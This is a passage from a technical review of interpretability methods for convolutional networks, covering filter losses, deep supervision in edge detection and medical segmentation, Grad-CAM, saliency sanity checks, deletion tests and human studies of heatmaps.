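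The filter loss has a clearer effect in the lower of the two modified layers. In VGG-16, instability there was 0.139 in the ordinary network, 0.134 with the masks, and 0.126 with both the masks and the filter loss. On a set of 30 animals, the figures were 0.142, 0.136 and 0.118.

Zhang and colleagues also measured what share of a channel's total response fell within the positive area of its mask, before the mask removed the rest. In VGG-16, the filter loss raised this share from 37% to 57%. The improvement is large, but the loss trains for nearly the same quantity, and 43% of the response still lay outside the supposed part.

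Part interpretability is a more independent test, because the training never used the part labels. A compact peak could have settled on the background, for example. But Zhang and colleagues calculated this score after the mask had removed stray responses, which makes good overlap easier to reach. The score fairly describes what later layers receive, but it doesn't show that the channel itself learned to detect only one part. They also didn't compare it with the score from the masks alone, so we can't tell how much the filter loss contributed.

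Zhang and colleagues recognize some limits of both measures. A channel may consistently detect half a head, or the area where the neck meets the body, and still score poorly on overlap because that part has no label. Location instability avoids this problem but fails for an animal like a snake, whose head and tail don't stay a fixed distance apart. They call the evaluation of filters an open problem. Neither measure tests whether people can tell what a channel detects, and location instability uses only the 100 images with the strongest responses for each landmark.

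### One part and one class per channel

The filter loss assumes that each image contains a single object and that different classes do not share parts. A dog's eye and a cat's eye therefore need separate filters. The left and right eyes of one cat also need separate filters, because each filter's map may have only one peak. Zhang and colleagues argue that a pattern repeated in several places is more likely to be a texture than a part.

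This excludes many useful features, such as the stripes of a zebra. Zhang and colleagues say that the method isn't suitable for textures or for low layers, where textures are common. The interpretable networks were also somewhat easier to fool with tiny deliberate changes to the image, although the difference was small compared with the variation between images. The researchers link this to the neglect of textures.

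The channels also concentrate on a few parts. When Zhang and colleagues labeled the channels of a network trained to recognize cats, 56% were for eyes and 33% for the nose and mouth. A person can interpret each channel on its own, but most of the channels cover only the cat's face.

Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the original templates suit only ball-shaped parts. They divide a layer's channels into groups instead. For each group, their loss rewards a high value of

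(similarity within the group) / (similarity of the group to all channels)

where the similarity of two channels is the correlation of their feature maps plus one. No template fixes the shape, so a group can respond to a bird's head or to the sky behind it. Shen and colleagues also applied the loss to residual networks and DenseNets. Zhang and colleagues had left out residual networks because shortcuts mix the patterns of different filters in one map.

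Other methods link channels to classes but not to object parts. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) places them in the same line of work as interpretable CNNs. One of them, *PICNN* (2023), gives each class its own cluster of channels and adds a second classification loss, for which the classifier receives only one cluster at a time. This shows which class a channel serves, but not what the channel detects.

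### A decision tree built on the channels

Reading a layer involves knowing how its channels affect the decision as well as naming them. In *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018) start with a network trained with the filter loss and have a person name the part each channel responds to. For each photograph, they multiply each channel's response by the gradient of the class score with respect to that channel. A head channel with a response of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 contributes about 0.6 to the score.

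The tree starts with one leaf per photograph. The method then repeatedly merges photographs whose channels the network weighs similarly, and each merged node drops the channels that matter little. Near the top, one node might cover standing birds that the network recognizes mainly by the head, and another might cover flying birds that it recognizes by the wings.

The short explanations at the top of the tree are rather inaccurate. For VGG-16 and birds, the second layer had about five nodes, and their estimates of each channel's contribution had an overlap of only 0.21 with the network's own, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.37 in the hundredth layer, which had 430 nodes, and 1 in the leaves, because each leaf stores the gradient for its own photograph. Using the second layer to classify images lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 91.5%.

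The tree did better on whole parts. Zhang and colleagues removed all the channels for one part and compared the change in the network's score with the tree's estimate. The average error in the second layer was 1.3% of the average score. This is good evidence that the contributions reflect what the network uses, but the part names are less certain. Zhang and colleagues describe the tree as approximate, partly because the filter loss only roughly ties each channel to a part.

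### Recent losses for diverse features

Newer methods still shape features with added losses, but some reject the idea of one class per feature. Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, argue that if a feature detects only one class, using it to explain that class adds no new information. Their method selects 50 of the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50 and assigns exactly five to each class. A class's score is the sum of its five features. With 200 bird species, each feature is assigned to 20 species on average, so it has to detect something they share.

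Before the selection, they train the network with a diversity loss. *CHiQPM* (2025), a later version of the method, also uses this loss. The loss turns each feature map into shares that add up to 1, takes the largest share across features at each position, and rewards a high total. Suppose two features on a 2 × 2 map each have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If both peak in the same cell, the total is 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.0. If they peak in different cells, it is 0.7 + 0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.6. The full formula also gives more weight to features that matter for the predicted class.

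In *DINO-QPM*, Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn (2026) apply the method to DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels. They leave the transformer unchanged and train a small network on top of it. They also add a sparsity loss, the average absolute response in the feature maps, which penalizes responses at any location. The table gives their results on the 200 bird species, in percent. Diversity is calculated for the five most important features and is close to the quantity that the diversity loss rewards. The last column is the share of the relevant response that falls on the bird.

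| Model | Accuracy | Diversity | Response on the bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 83.9 | 57.1 | 60.7 |
| ResNet-50 with QPM | 82.9 | 89.6 | 82.9 |
| DINOv2 with a linear probe | 87.9 | 50.9 | 42.6 |
| DINO-QPM before selecting features | 78.1 | 91.8 | 32.7 |
| DINO-QPM | 88.3 | 90.1 | 95.0 |

In the ResNet-50, the procedure made the features much more diverse and lowered accuracy by one point. DINO-QPM was slightly more accurate than the linear probe. Its explanations can be very short. For example, Brewer's blackbird and the rusty blackbird share four of their five features, and the fifth feature of Brewer's blackbird responds to the beak.

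The fourth row suggests that diversity is a weak sign of readable parts. That model used the diversity loss and had the highest diversity in the table, but two-thirds of its relevant response fell outside the bird. Features can respond in different places but still mostly to leaves and branches. Zimmermann and colleagues report that a stronger diversity loss raises the diversity score, while a stronger sparsity loss raises both accuracy and the share of the response on the bird.

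A response that falls entirely on the bird may not correspond to a part that people can name, and none of these scores involves a person identifying a feature. The added losses also affect only the small network on top. DINOv2 stays frozen, so its hidden layers are as hard to read as before.

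## Segmentation networks: intermediate outputs that can be viewed

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as tumour or healthy tissue. An auxiliary head on such a network outputs a picture that a person can compare with the original image, whereas a head on an image classifier outputs a list of class scores. The heads need no extra labels, because the hand-drawn masks used to train the final output can also train them. The picture shows the head's prediction, but not the channels beneath the head.

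### Edge maps at five depths

Xie and Tu (2015), two of the inventors of deeply-supervised nets, soon applied the method to a task of this kind, finding the edges of objects in photographs. In *Holistically-Nested Edge Detection*, they started from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, removed its fully connected layers and attached a head to the last convolution in each of its five stages. At every position, the head computes a weighted sum of the channels, and a sigmoid turns the sum into the probability of an edge. They call the resulting map a side output.

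Each value in a deeper side output depends on a larger patch of the photograph, but the values are further apart. The table gives the patch size and spacing in pixels. The F-score combines the share of predicted edges that match human drawings with the share of human-drawn edges that appear in the map. A perfect score is 1.

| Side output | Width of the patch | Spacing of the values | F-score alone |
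|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.595 |
| 2 | 14 | 2 | 0.697 |
| 3 | 40 | 4 | 0.738 |
| 4 | 92 | 8 | 0.740 |
| 5 | 196 | 16 | 0.606 |

(The paper reports exactly the same scores for side outputs 2 and 3 as for two competing networks, so one of its tables may contain a copying mistake.)

Interpolation enlarges the smaller maps to the size of the photograph. For a photograph of 320 × 480 pixels, the fifth map has only about 20 × 30 values, so it looks blurred however good the features are.

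About 90% of pixels are not edges, so a head could get most pixels right by predicting no edges. The companion loss therefore multiplies the error on each edge pixel by 0.9, the share of non-edge pixels, and the error on every other pixel by 0.1. The deepest heads also could not reproduce faint edges, and training them to do so made their gradients explode. Xie and Tu solved this by counting a pixel as an edge only if at least three people had marked it.

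The network combines the five side outputs into one fused map:

Ŷ = σ(h₁A₁ + h₂A₂ + h₃A₃ + h₄A₄ + h₅A₅)

Here Aₘ is the map of head m before its sigmoid, hₘ is a learned weight and σ is the sigmoid. Training minimizes the loss of the fused map plus the five companion losses, all with equal weight.

### With and without the companion losses

Xie and Tu also trained the same network on the loss of the fused map alone, so nothing required each of its five heads to produce a good edge map. Average precision summarizes accuracy over all possible thresholds for calling a pixel an edge. The second pair of rows comes from a later round of training on more varied image sizes.

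| Training | F-score | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Fused map only | 0.771 | 0.738 |
| With companion losses | 0.782 | 0.787 |
| Fused map only, retrained | 0.785 | 0.730 |
| With companion losses, retrained | 0.790 | 0.811 |

Companion losses hardly changed the F-scores, but they changed the side outputs a lot. With them, the outputs became steadily coarser in deeper layers and kept the important object boundaries. Without them, the early maps had no clear order and the later ones lost many boundaries.

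This is better evidence for readability than the first-layer feature maps of Lee and colleagues, because anyone can compare an edge map with the edges in the photograph. But the maps would look better even if the features were no easier to read. Suppose two heads each have a fusion weight of 0.5, and a pixel lies on a real edge. If the heads give it scores of 5 and −3, the sum is 1 and the fused probability is 73%. Scores of 1 and 1 give the same result, so the fused loss is the same in both cases. A companion loss on the second head penalizes the first case more, because that head's own map gives the pixel a probability of only 5% and the edge is missing from it.

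Some of the improvement may therefore come from the heads' own weights rather than the trunk. Linear probes on both trunks would separate the two effects. Xie and Tu write that deep supervision "guides the learning of more transparent features", but the table they cite for this contains only accuracy scores.

Their design does let a reader calculate exactly how much each of the five side outputs contributed to any pixel of the fused map, because the fused map depends on the photograph only through them. A side output's appearance is a poor guide to its contribution. The fifth does badly alone, but including it in a plain average of the side outputs raises the F-score from 0.760 to 0.774.

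### UNet++: four masks from one network

Much of the later work on deep supervision concerns medical scans and usually starts from U-Net. The first half of U-Net, the encoder, shrinks the image in several stages, and the second half, the decoder, enlarges it again. Skip connections carry the encoder's detailed feature maps to the decoder stage of the same size.

*UNet++* (Zhou, Siddiquee and colleagues, 2019) adds convolution blocks between the encoder and decoder of a U-Net. The resulting network contains four U-Nets of increasing depth that share an encoder, and each ends in a block at full image size. A head on each of these blocks mixes the channels with a 1 × 1 convolution and applies a sigmoid. Many other segmentation networks have heads along the decoder, where the maps are smaller, and must enlarge their predictions before comparing them with the correct mask.

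All four heads have a weight of 1 in the training loss. After training, users can average their masks or keep a single head and delete every block that does not feed into it. An earlier version of the work, *UNet++* (2018), calls these options accurate mode and fast mode.

The table shows the overlap between predicted and correct masks, as IoU in percent. The version without deep supervision trains only on the deepest head's loss.

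| Task | Without deep supervision | With deep supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons (electron microscopy) | 88.92 | 89.33 |
| Cells | 91.03 | 91.21 |
| Nuclei | 92.44 | 92.37 |
| Brain tumours | 90.86 | 91.21 |
| Liver | 82.51 | 82.60 |
| Lung nodules (3D version) | 76.24 | 77.05 |

The gains are small, and Zhou and colleagues call deep supervision marginally effective at best except on the neurons and lung nodules. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of deep supervision, because the deeply supervised network averages four masks while the other uses one, and averaging several predictions often helps by itself.

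Deep supervision is more clearly useful for making the network smaller. Using the third head instead of the fourth cut running time by 32.2% and memory by 75.6%, and lowered IoU by only 0.6 points. The shallowest U-Net also scored about 5 points higher on liver segmentation when trained inside the full network than when trained alone. Its mask therefore shows what it can predict after the deeper parts have helped shape its features, not what a shallow network would have learned alone.

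Zhou and colleagues also display the hidden layers by averaging all of a block's feature maps into one picture. In UNet++, these pictures gradually approach the tumour's shape from block to block, and the researchers credit this mainly to the new connections. But averaging 32 channels hides what each one responds to. For example, if one channel marked the tumour and another the skull, the picture would show both.

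### Heads in recent medical networks

Recent papers use the heads mostly to aid training. In *Synthetic-to-Real Transfer Learning for Chromatin-Sensitive PWS Microscopy*, Arafat and Poudel (2025) outline cell nuclei with a network called CFU-Net. They attach three heads to its decoder and remove all three after training.

The Dice score measures accuracy as twice the number of pixels that the predicted and correct masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes. If the predicted mask has 100 pixels, the correct one has 80 and they share 72, Dice is 144/180 = 0.80 and intersection over union (IoU) is 72/108 = 0.67. On computer-generated images, adding the heads raised Dice from 0.9820 to 0.9879.

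There are two reasons to doubt so small a gain. First, the full network's reported IoU (0.9895) is higher than its reported Dice score (0.9879), which is impossible for the same masks. On a single mask, a Dice score of 0.9879 corresponds to an IoU of about 0.976. Second, the paper elsewhere reports that the network's average Dice score on the 200 test images of this type is 0.968, which is lower than 0.9879 by more than three times the claimed gain.

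Uddin, Sarmun and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local Detail and Global Context*, outline bone tumours in X-rays. Their three heads produce maps of 16 × 16, 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 values, which are then enlarged to 256 × 256. The heads' losses have weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, which a further factor of 0.4 reduces to 0.08, 0.08 and 0.04 relative to the loss of the final mask. Uddin and colleagues list the benefits as better gradient flow, features at several scales, regularization and faster training, and do not include interpretability.

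Supervising more stages does not always improve segmentation. In *GET*, Rahman, Al Banna and colleagues (2026) use a network that works on compressed versions of the image and mask, so its intermediate outputs can be viewed only after a separate, frozen decoder expands them. They tested extra losses on the expanded masks at three stages. On breast ultrasound, Dice was 88.51% with no extra mask loss, 90.76% with one at the finest stage and 89.78% with all three. On microscope images of glands, the figures were 89.07%, 89.24% and 88.67%, in the same order.

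The pattern fits the earlier evidence that a demanding target can harm a layer unsuited to it, but it is only suggestive. The ultrasound test set has 31 images, and Rahman and colleagues chose the best saved version of each network by its score on the test images. The differences on the gland images are about the same size as the variation between runs.

### Does anyone measure the interpretability?

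Dong and Chen's *CiUNet* (2026) makes the strongest claim for interpretability among these recent papers. The network combines a convolutional encoder with a transformer to outline eight abdominal organs in CT scans. It has heads on two decoder layers, Layer1 and Layer2. Dong and Chen write that the heads make intermediate features more interpretable, align them with clinical expectations and reduce the "black-box nature" of the transformer.

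They report no test of this. Their measurements are Dice and a boundary distance called HD95, which is roughly the distance in millimetres that only the worst 5% of boundary errors exceed. They compared networks with and without the heads at the best saved point of each:

| | Without heads | With heads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice, % | 83.54 | 83.72 |
| HD95, mm (lower is better) | 11.26 | 12.13 |
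| Gallbladder Dice, % | 73.61 | 79.47 |
| Pancreas Dice, % | 62.15 | 59.31 |

Mean Dice rose by 0.18 points, but the boundary distance got worse. With only 12 scans in the test set, this is little evidence of any overall benefit. Dong and Chen also found that a head on Layer3 made the convolutional features too dominant and reduced performance, but they give no figures. In one passage they describe the heads more modestly, as "an exploratory attempt to visualize deep semantic representations". This description is fair, because a head trained to draw organs will tend to produce plausible pictures of them, which mainly confirm that the training worked.

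The literature as a whole offers little more. *A Comprehensive Review on Deep Supervision* lists transparency among the method's four main benefits. By transparency it mostly means that engineers can monitor each head's loss during training, which might help them decide where to put the heads. In discussing a breast ultrasound network, it even counts smoother gradients as an improvement in transparency. It cites Lee and colleagues for the general claim and describes no experiment in which people tried to understand a hidden layer.

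### Does the final mask use the picture?

The same review sorts networks by what happens to the heads' predictions, and this matters a good deal to anyone who views them:

- **The final output ignores them.** CFU-Net is an example, since its heads are gone by the time anyone uses it. Even if an engineer kept them, editing their masks would change nothing.
- **The final output combines them.** The fused edge map does this, and so does UNet++ when it averages its masks. Suppose the four heads of UNet++ give a pixel tumour probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1. The average is 0.625, so the pixel counts as tumour, although the deepest head alone would call it healthy.
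- **The trunk takes them back in.** In one network for brain tumours, a supervised map tells later layers which regions to emphasize. The picture can then affect the final mask, but one has to change it and rerun the network to find out how much.

When the final output does not use the side outputs, they have the same limitation as linear probes, because later layers may rely on other features.

### What a clinician could check

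A radiologist who could view all four UNet++ masks for a lung scan could check whether each one lies in the right place and roughly follows the visible boundary. If a small nodule appears in the second and third masks but not in the fourth, the radiologist has a reason to look at that spot again. An engineer could use the same masks to find the depth at which the network starts to confuse a nodule with a blood vessel.

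It is unclear how useful such warnings would be. Shallower heads are often less accurate, so many disagreements would be false alarms. One could test this by showing radiologists either only the final mask or all four, then counting how many of the network's errors they catch and how many correct masks they make worse.

Agreement between the heads' masks is only weak evidence that they are correct. The heads share a trunk and learned from the same human-drawn masks, so they can all make the same mistake. If the annotators regularly left out the faint rim of a tumour, every head would learn to leave it out too.

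The radiologist also can't tell from the masks why the network marked a region. The mask would look the same whether the network responded to brightness, texture, position or a combination of these. The channels beneath the head remain unnamed, because a 1 × 1 convolution can combine individually meaningless channels into a clean outline. For example, a bone tumour network might have learned to look for tumours near a metal implant. All its intermediate masks could still outline the tumour correctly, and the radiologist would discover the problem only by trying X-rays without an implant.

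## Heatmaps of the final decision and of intermediate heads

Heatmaps are meant to show which parts of an image led to a prediction, whether the prediction comes from the final output or from an auxiliary head. A segmentation head's mask shows only the prediction itself, not what led to it.

### Class activation mapping and Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced class activation mapping for networks that end in global average pooling, which reduces each feature map of the last convolutional layer to one number, followed by a linear classifier. The score for one class is

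S = Σₖ wₖ Σₚ fₖ(p)

where fₖ(p) is the response of channel k at position p, and wₖ is the class's weight for that channel. (The formula leaves out the bias and the division by the number of positions.) Adding up the same products position by position gives

S = Σₚ M(p), with M(p) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(p)

M is the class activation map. Its values add up to the class score, so each value is exactly what its position contributed. Enlarging M to the size of the photograph gives the heatmap. The enlargement is less exact, because a response in a deep layer depends on a large patch of the photograph, not just the pixels beneath it.

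AlexNet and VGG end in fully connected layers, so Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain. The error on ImageNet rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for a VGG network and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers reduced AlexNet's error to 44.9%.

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for a special ending by computing each channel's weight from gradients:

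αₖ = (1/Z) Σₚ ∂y/∂Aₖ(p)

L(p) = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(p))

Here y is the class score before softmax, Aₖ is the feature map of channel k, and Z is the number of positions in it. The weight αₖ is the average gradient of the score over the channel's map, and the ReLU keeps only the positions that count in favour of the class. In a network that ends in average pooling, Grad-CAM gives the class activation map, apart from a constant factor and the ReLU. But it also works on other convolutional networks, without retraining, and on any convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps distinguish classes much less well in shallower layers.

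In other networks, the map is only an approximation, because averaging the gradient discards where it was large. Suppose the gradient for one channel of a 2 × 2 map is 4 at the top left and 0 elsewhere, so its average is 1. If the channel responds only at the bottom right, with a value of 2, Grad-CAM assigns that position a 2, although a small change there would not affect the score. A later variant, HiResCAM, multiplies each response by the gradient at the same position, which gives 0 everywhere in this example.

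Grad-CAM can expose bias in a network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, and the heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training photographs, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added photographs of female doctors and male nurses to the training set, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

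Two other methods produce heatmaps at the level of individual pixels. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the class score and works backward layer by layer, dividing the score among each layer's inputs roughly in proportion to their contributions. Integrated gradients gradually changes a baseline, such as a solid black image, into the input image, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline.

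### Maps that ignore the network

A heatmap can look convincing even if it hardly depends on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, until none of the learned weights remained. A map that explains what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced. In the other test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorized over 95% of them, and compared their maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

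Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail, also failed.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the values changed almost as soon as the top layers became random, but a viewer who ignored the signs could still make out the bird in the photograph several steps later. The method multiplies the gradients by the image, so the bird's outline shows through whatever the gradients are. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which uses no network, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

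Grad-CAM passed less clearly than people often assume. On one measure of image similarity, its maps from the partly randomized Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as guided backpropagation's maps did. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also showed that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed too. A map that passes depends on the trained weights but may still highlight the wrong part of the image.

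### Deleting the marked regions

A deletion test checks more directly whether the highlighted regions affect the network's prediction. It removes regions of the image in the order the heatmap ranks them, from most to least important, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the ranking is correct, confidence should fall quickly.

The score is the area under the confidence curve, and lower is better. Suppose confidence starts at 0.9 and one removes a quarter of the image at a time. With one map, confidence falls to 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, and the area is about 0.43. With another, it falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and the area is 0.60. The first map ranked the important regions higher. An insertion test instead restores the highest-ranked regions to an empty image, so a larger area is better.

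In a related test, Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of 2,510 photographs and compared the drop in the class score with the heatmap. The rank correlation was highest for Grad-CAM but still weak, at 0.254, against 0.208 for class activation mapping and 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

The main difficulty is that removing part of a photograph means putting something else in its place. A black square may lower the network's confidence just because the network has never seen one. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement matters for a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They filled the removed regions with black or white, or used attention masking, which stops the transformer from receiving any information from those regions. The table gives deletion scores for three of their seven methods and for removal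 in random order.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Every method looks about as good as chance with black squares, but the same Grad-CAM maps are far better than chance with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues trust attention masking most, but it isn't available for convolutional networks. HiResCAM does worse than Grad-CAM in every column, even though its formula preserves the position of the gradient.

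The network in this study was right only 57% of the time and was tested on 116 scans, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to other networks, though the warning about replacement probably does. Poolpol and colleagues also describe an earlier benchmark that retrained the network after each removal so that it could adapt to the altered images. In that benchmark, several heatmap methods did little better than random rankings.

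### What people learn from heatmaps

The first human studies of Grad-CAM provide weak support for it. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 people which of two objects in a photograph a map was highlighting. Participants answered correctly in 61% of cases with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation. But Guided Grad-CAM later failed the sanity checks, and people can name the highlighted object without understanding the network.

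Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) set a harder test in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and heatmaps, then predicted the network's answers for seven new images without heatmaps. Some participants studied the images without heatmaps, and a control group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network. Of 1,150 people recruited online, 723 passed the screening.

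In the first of the three tasks, the network told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. In the second, the network sorted leaves into two plant families that are hard for a layperson to tell apart. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the percentage of the network's answers that people predicted correctly in the last round.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
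|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the network | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradients | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Grad-CAM helped a lot with the huskies and wolves. On the leaves, plain gradients were significantly better than no heatmap over the three rounds, but Grad-CAM was not. On the foxes, none of the six methods tested helped.

Colin and colleagues think the foxes were hard because a heatmap shows which parts of an image affected the network's decision, but not which features of those parts mattered. A person can guess the rule if the map marks the snow behind a husky, but if it marks the ears of both kinds of fox, the person still doesn't know whether their size, shape or colour mattered. Consistent with this, methods helped less when the marked regions of the two classes looked more alike. Methods with better deletion scores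 did not tend to help people more, and if anything helped slightly less.

Heatmaps can also make people trust wrong answers. In Kim, Meister and colleagues' *HIVE* (2021), groups of 50 people saw a bird photograph with a Grad-CAM map for the network's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones.

Kim and colleagues also showed people four maps for the same photograph, one for each of four possible species, and asked them to pick the map for the correct species without telling them the species' names. People chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's own prediction was correct, but only 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The maps were therefore least useful when the network was wrong, which is when people most needed help. The participants were not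 bird experts, who might have done better.

### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether a heatmap is right. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) explains that people can outline an object in a photograph but not the evidence a network used. A map that correctly marks the snow behind a husky will score badly if the test rewards overlap with the dog. The paper still reports overlap, deletion and insertion scores, but treats them all as imperfect. It leaves out average drop and average increase, two once-popular measures, because other researchers had found a flaw in them.

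Deletion and insertion remain standard, and researchers now take more care over what replaces the removed pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-coloured and blurred replacements. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary choice, but all three still produce images unlike those the network trained on. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) favours replacing a region with pixels from a matching source image, which is possible only when such an image exists. It reports a negative result for heatmaps placed over a frozen detector of AI-generated images. It also warns that papers on such detectors often show only a few example maps, too few for a reader to tell whether a map is informative or marks much the same area every time.

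User studies of heatmaps do not always measure how well people understand the network. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants named the object from a heatmap and a masked image, then chose the clearest of several heatmaps, including one from Grad-CAM. These tasks favor maps that show the object well, whether or not the network relied on it. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies, separates tasks about the image from tasks about the AI because the two can give different results. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that even recent measures miss much of what users need.

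A better design varies the quality of the map and tests whether people notice. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) does this with graphs of values over time instead of photographs. Four groups learned to predict a simulated AI's answers from heatmaps that overlapped with the decisive region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. The researchers knew which region was decisive only because they built the AI's rule themselves.

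### A head and the final output at the same layer

Heatmaps make it easy to compare an auxiliary head with the final decision, because both maps can be drawn from the same hidden layer. For example, a layer might have two 2 × 2 feature maps for a photograph of a truck. Channel 1 responds only at the top left, to grey sky, and channel 2 only at the bottom right, to a wheel. An auxiliary head pools the channels and gives them weights of 1.0 and 0.1 for "truck". The gradients of the final truck score, averaged over each feature map, are 0.2 and 1.0.

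| | Top left (sky) | Bottom right (wheel) |
|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Class activation map of the head | 1.0 × 4 = 4 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 |
| Grad-CAM for the final output | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | 1.0 × 2 = 2 |

The head's map highlights the sky, but the final decision depends mostly on the wheel. Both maps are correct because they describe different scores. Setting channel 2 to zero lowers the head's score (the sum over its map) only from 4.2 to 4. It lowers the final score by about 2, assuming the gradient is the same at every position and doesn't change as the channel shrinks.

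Even in a deeply supervised network, an intermediate head's heatmap explains that head's prediction rather than the network's final decision, because the companion loss does not make the later layers weigh the channels the way the head does.

### Early heads that are right when the output is wrong

The predictions of intermediate heads can be informative even without heatmaps. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six heads to each of four kinds of convolutional network, after about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the network's computation. Each head shrinks the feature maps to at most 4 × 4 and applies a linear classifier.

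The heads were trained either on a frozen trunk, which makes them in effect linear probes, or jointly with the trunk. In joint training, the weight of each companion loss starts at 0.01 and rises to the head's share of the computation, so the first head ends at 0.15 and the last at 0.9. This gives the early layers time to settle and keeps the weakest heads from dominating.

In a VGG-16 trained on Tiny ImageNet, with frozen weights, the final output misclassified 41% of the test images. For 16% of all test images, the final output was wrong but at least one intermediate head was right. Kaya and colleagues call this the destructive effect of overthinking and found it in up to half of a network's errors.

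The figure is too high an estimate of how much the later layers destroy. The six intermediate heads provide six extra guesses, and when an image could plausibly be a banana or an ice cream, one of them is quite likely to happen to be right. Nobody can tell which head is right without already knowing the answer. When Kaya and colleagues stopped the network at the first sufficiently confident head, VGG-16's accuracy rose from 58.6% to 60.4% at best, far short of the 75% it would have reached if it had always chosen a correct prediction when there was one.

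Disagreement between the heads is still a useful warning that a prediction may be wrong. Kaya and colleagues measure it by adding up the absolute differences between each head's class probabilities and those of the final output. If a head gives banana 0.8 and ice cream 0.2, and the final output gives 0.1 and 0.9, that head contributes 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. They rescale the total so that a typical training image scores about zero. Correct predictions averaged −0.29 and wrong ones 0.71.

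Disagreement identified errors better than the network's own confidence did. Only 5.5% of the errors showed less disagreement than an average correct prediction, whereas 24% had higher confidence. A person checking the network's answers could use the disagreement score to decide which images to re-examine.

Kaya and colleagues also drew Grad-CAM maps for images that only the first head classified correctly. In one photograph, the first head relied on the overall shape of a banana, while the final classifier relied on its exposed top and predicted ice cream. They conclude that later layers can pick up confusing details.

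The examples fit this explanation but are weak evidence for it, since there were only 46 such images, compared with 4,135 errors. The two maps also probably come from different layers, because Grad-CAM normally uses the last convolutional layer below the classifier it explains. Some of the difference between the maps may therefore reflect the layers' resolution and not the image features each classifier uses. Drawing the final output's map at the first head's layer too would help to separate these two causes. Kaya and colleagues did not test whether the maps helped anyone understand or predict the network's errors.

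### One heatmap for each branch

Palacio, Engler and colleagues (2021), in *Contextual Classification Using Self-Supervised Auxiliary Models for Deep Neural Networks*, give each head an easier task than naming the class. Their heads, which they call branches, predict which group of classes an image belongs to. An algorithm forms the groups without new labels by putting together classes that an already trained network often confuses. For ImageNet, they attached three branches to a ResNet-50, with 200, 334 and 500 groups.

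After training, the network still uses the branches for its final prediction, multiplying each class's probability by the branches' probabilities for its groups. If the main classifier gives "dial phone" 0.5 and "slide rule" 0.4, and a single branch gives their groups 0.3 and 0.6, the products are 0.15 and 0.24, so the prediction changes to "slide rule". A branch's heatmap therefore explains part of the final decision, unlike the heatmap of a head that doesn't contribute to the final output.

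Palacio and colleagues have a sensible response to the problem with the foxes. They draw a class activation map for each branch and list the classes in the group it predicted. For a photograph of a slide rule, the groups included pill bottles and the mouthpieces of baby bottles. These often have evenly spaced markings, so the researchers infer that the network recognized the slide rule by its markings. An ordinary heatmap would mark the same kind of region but not suggest what mattered there.

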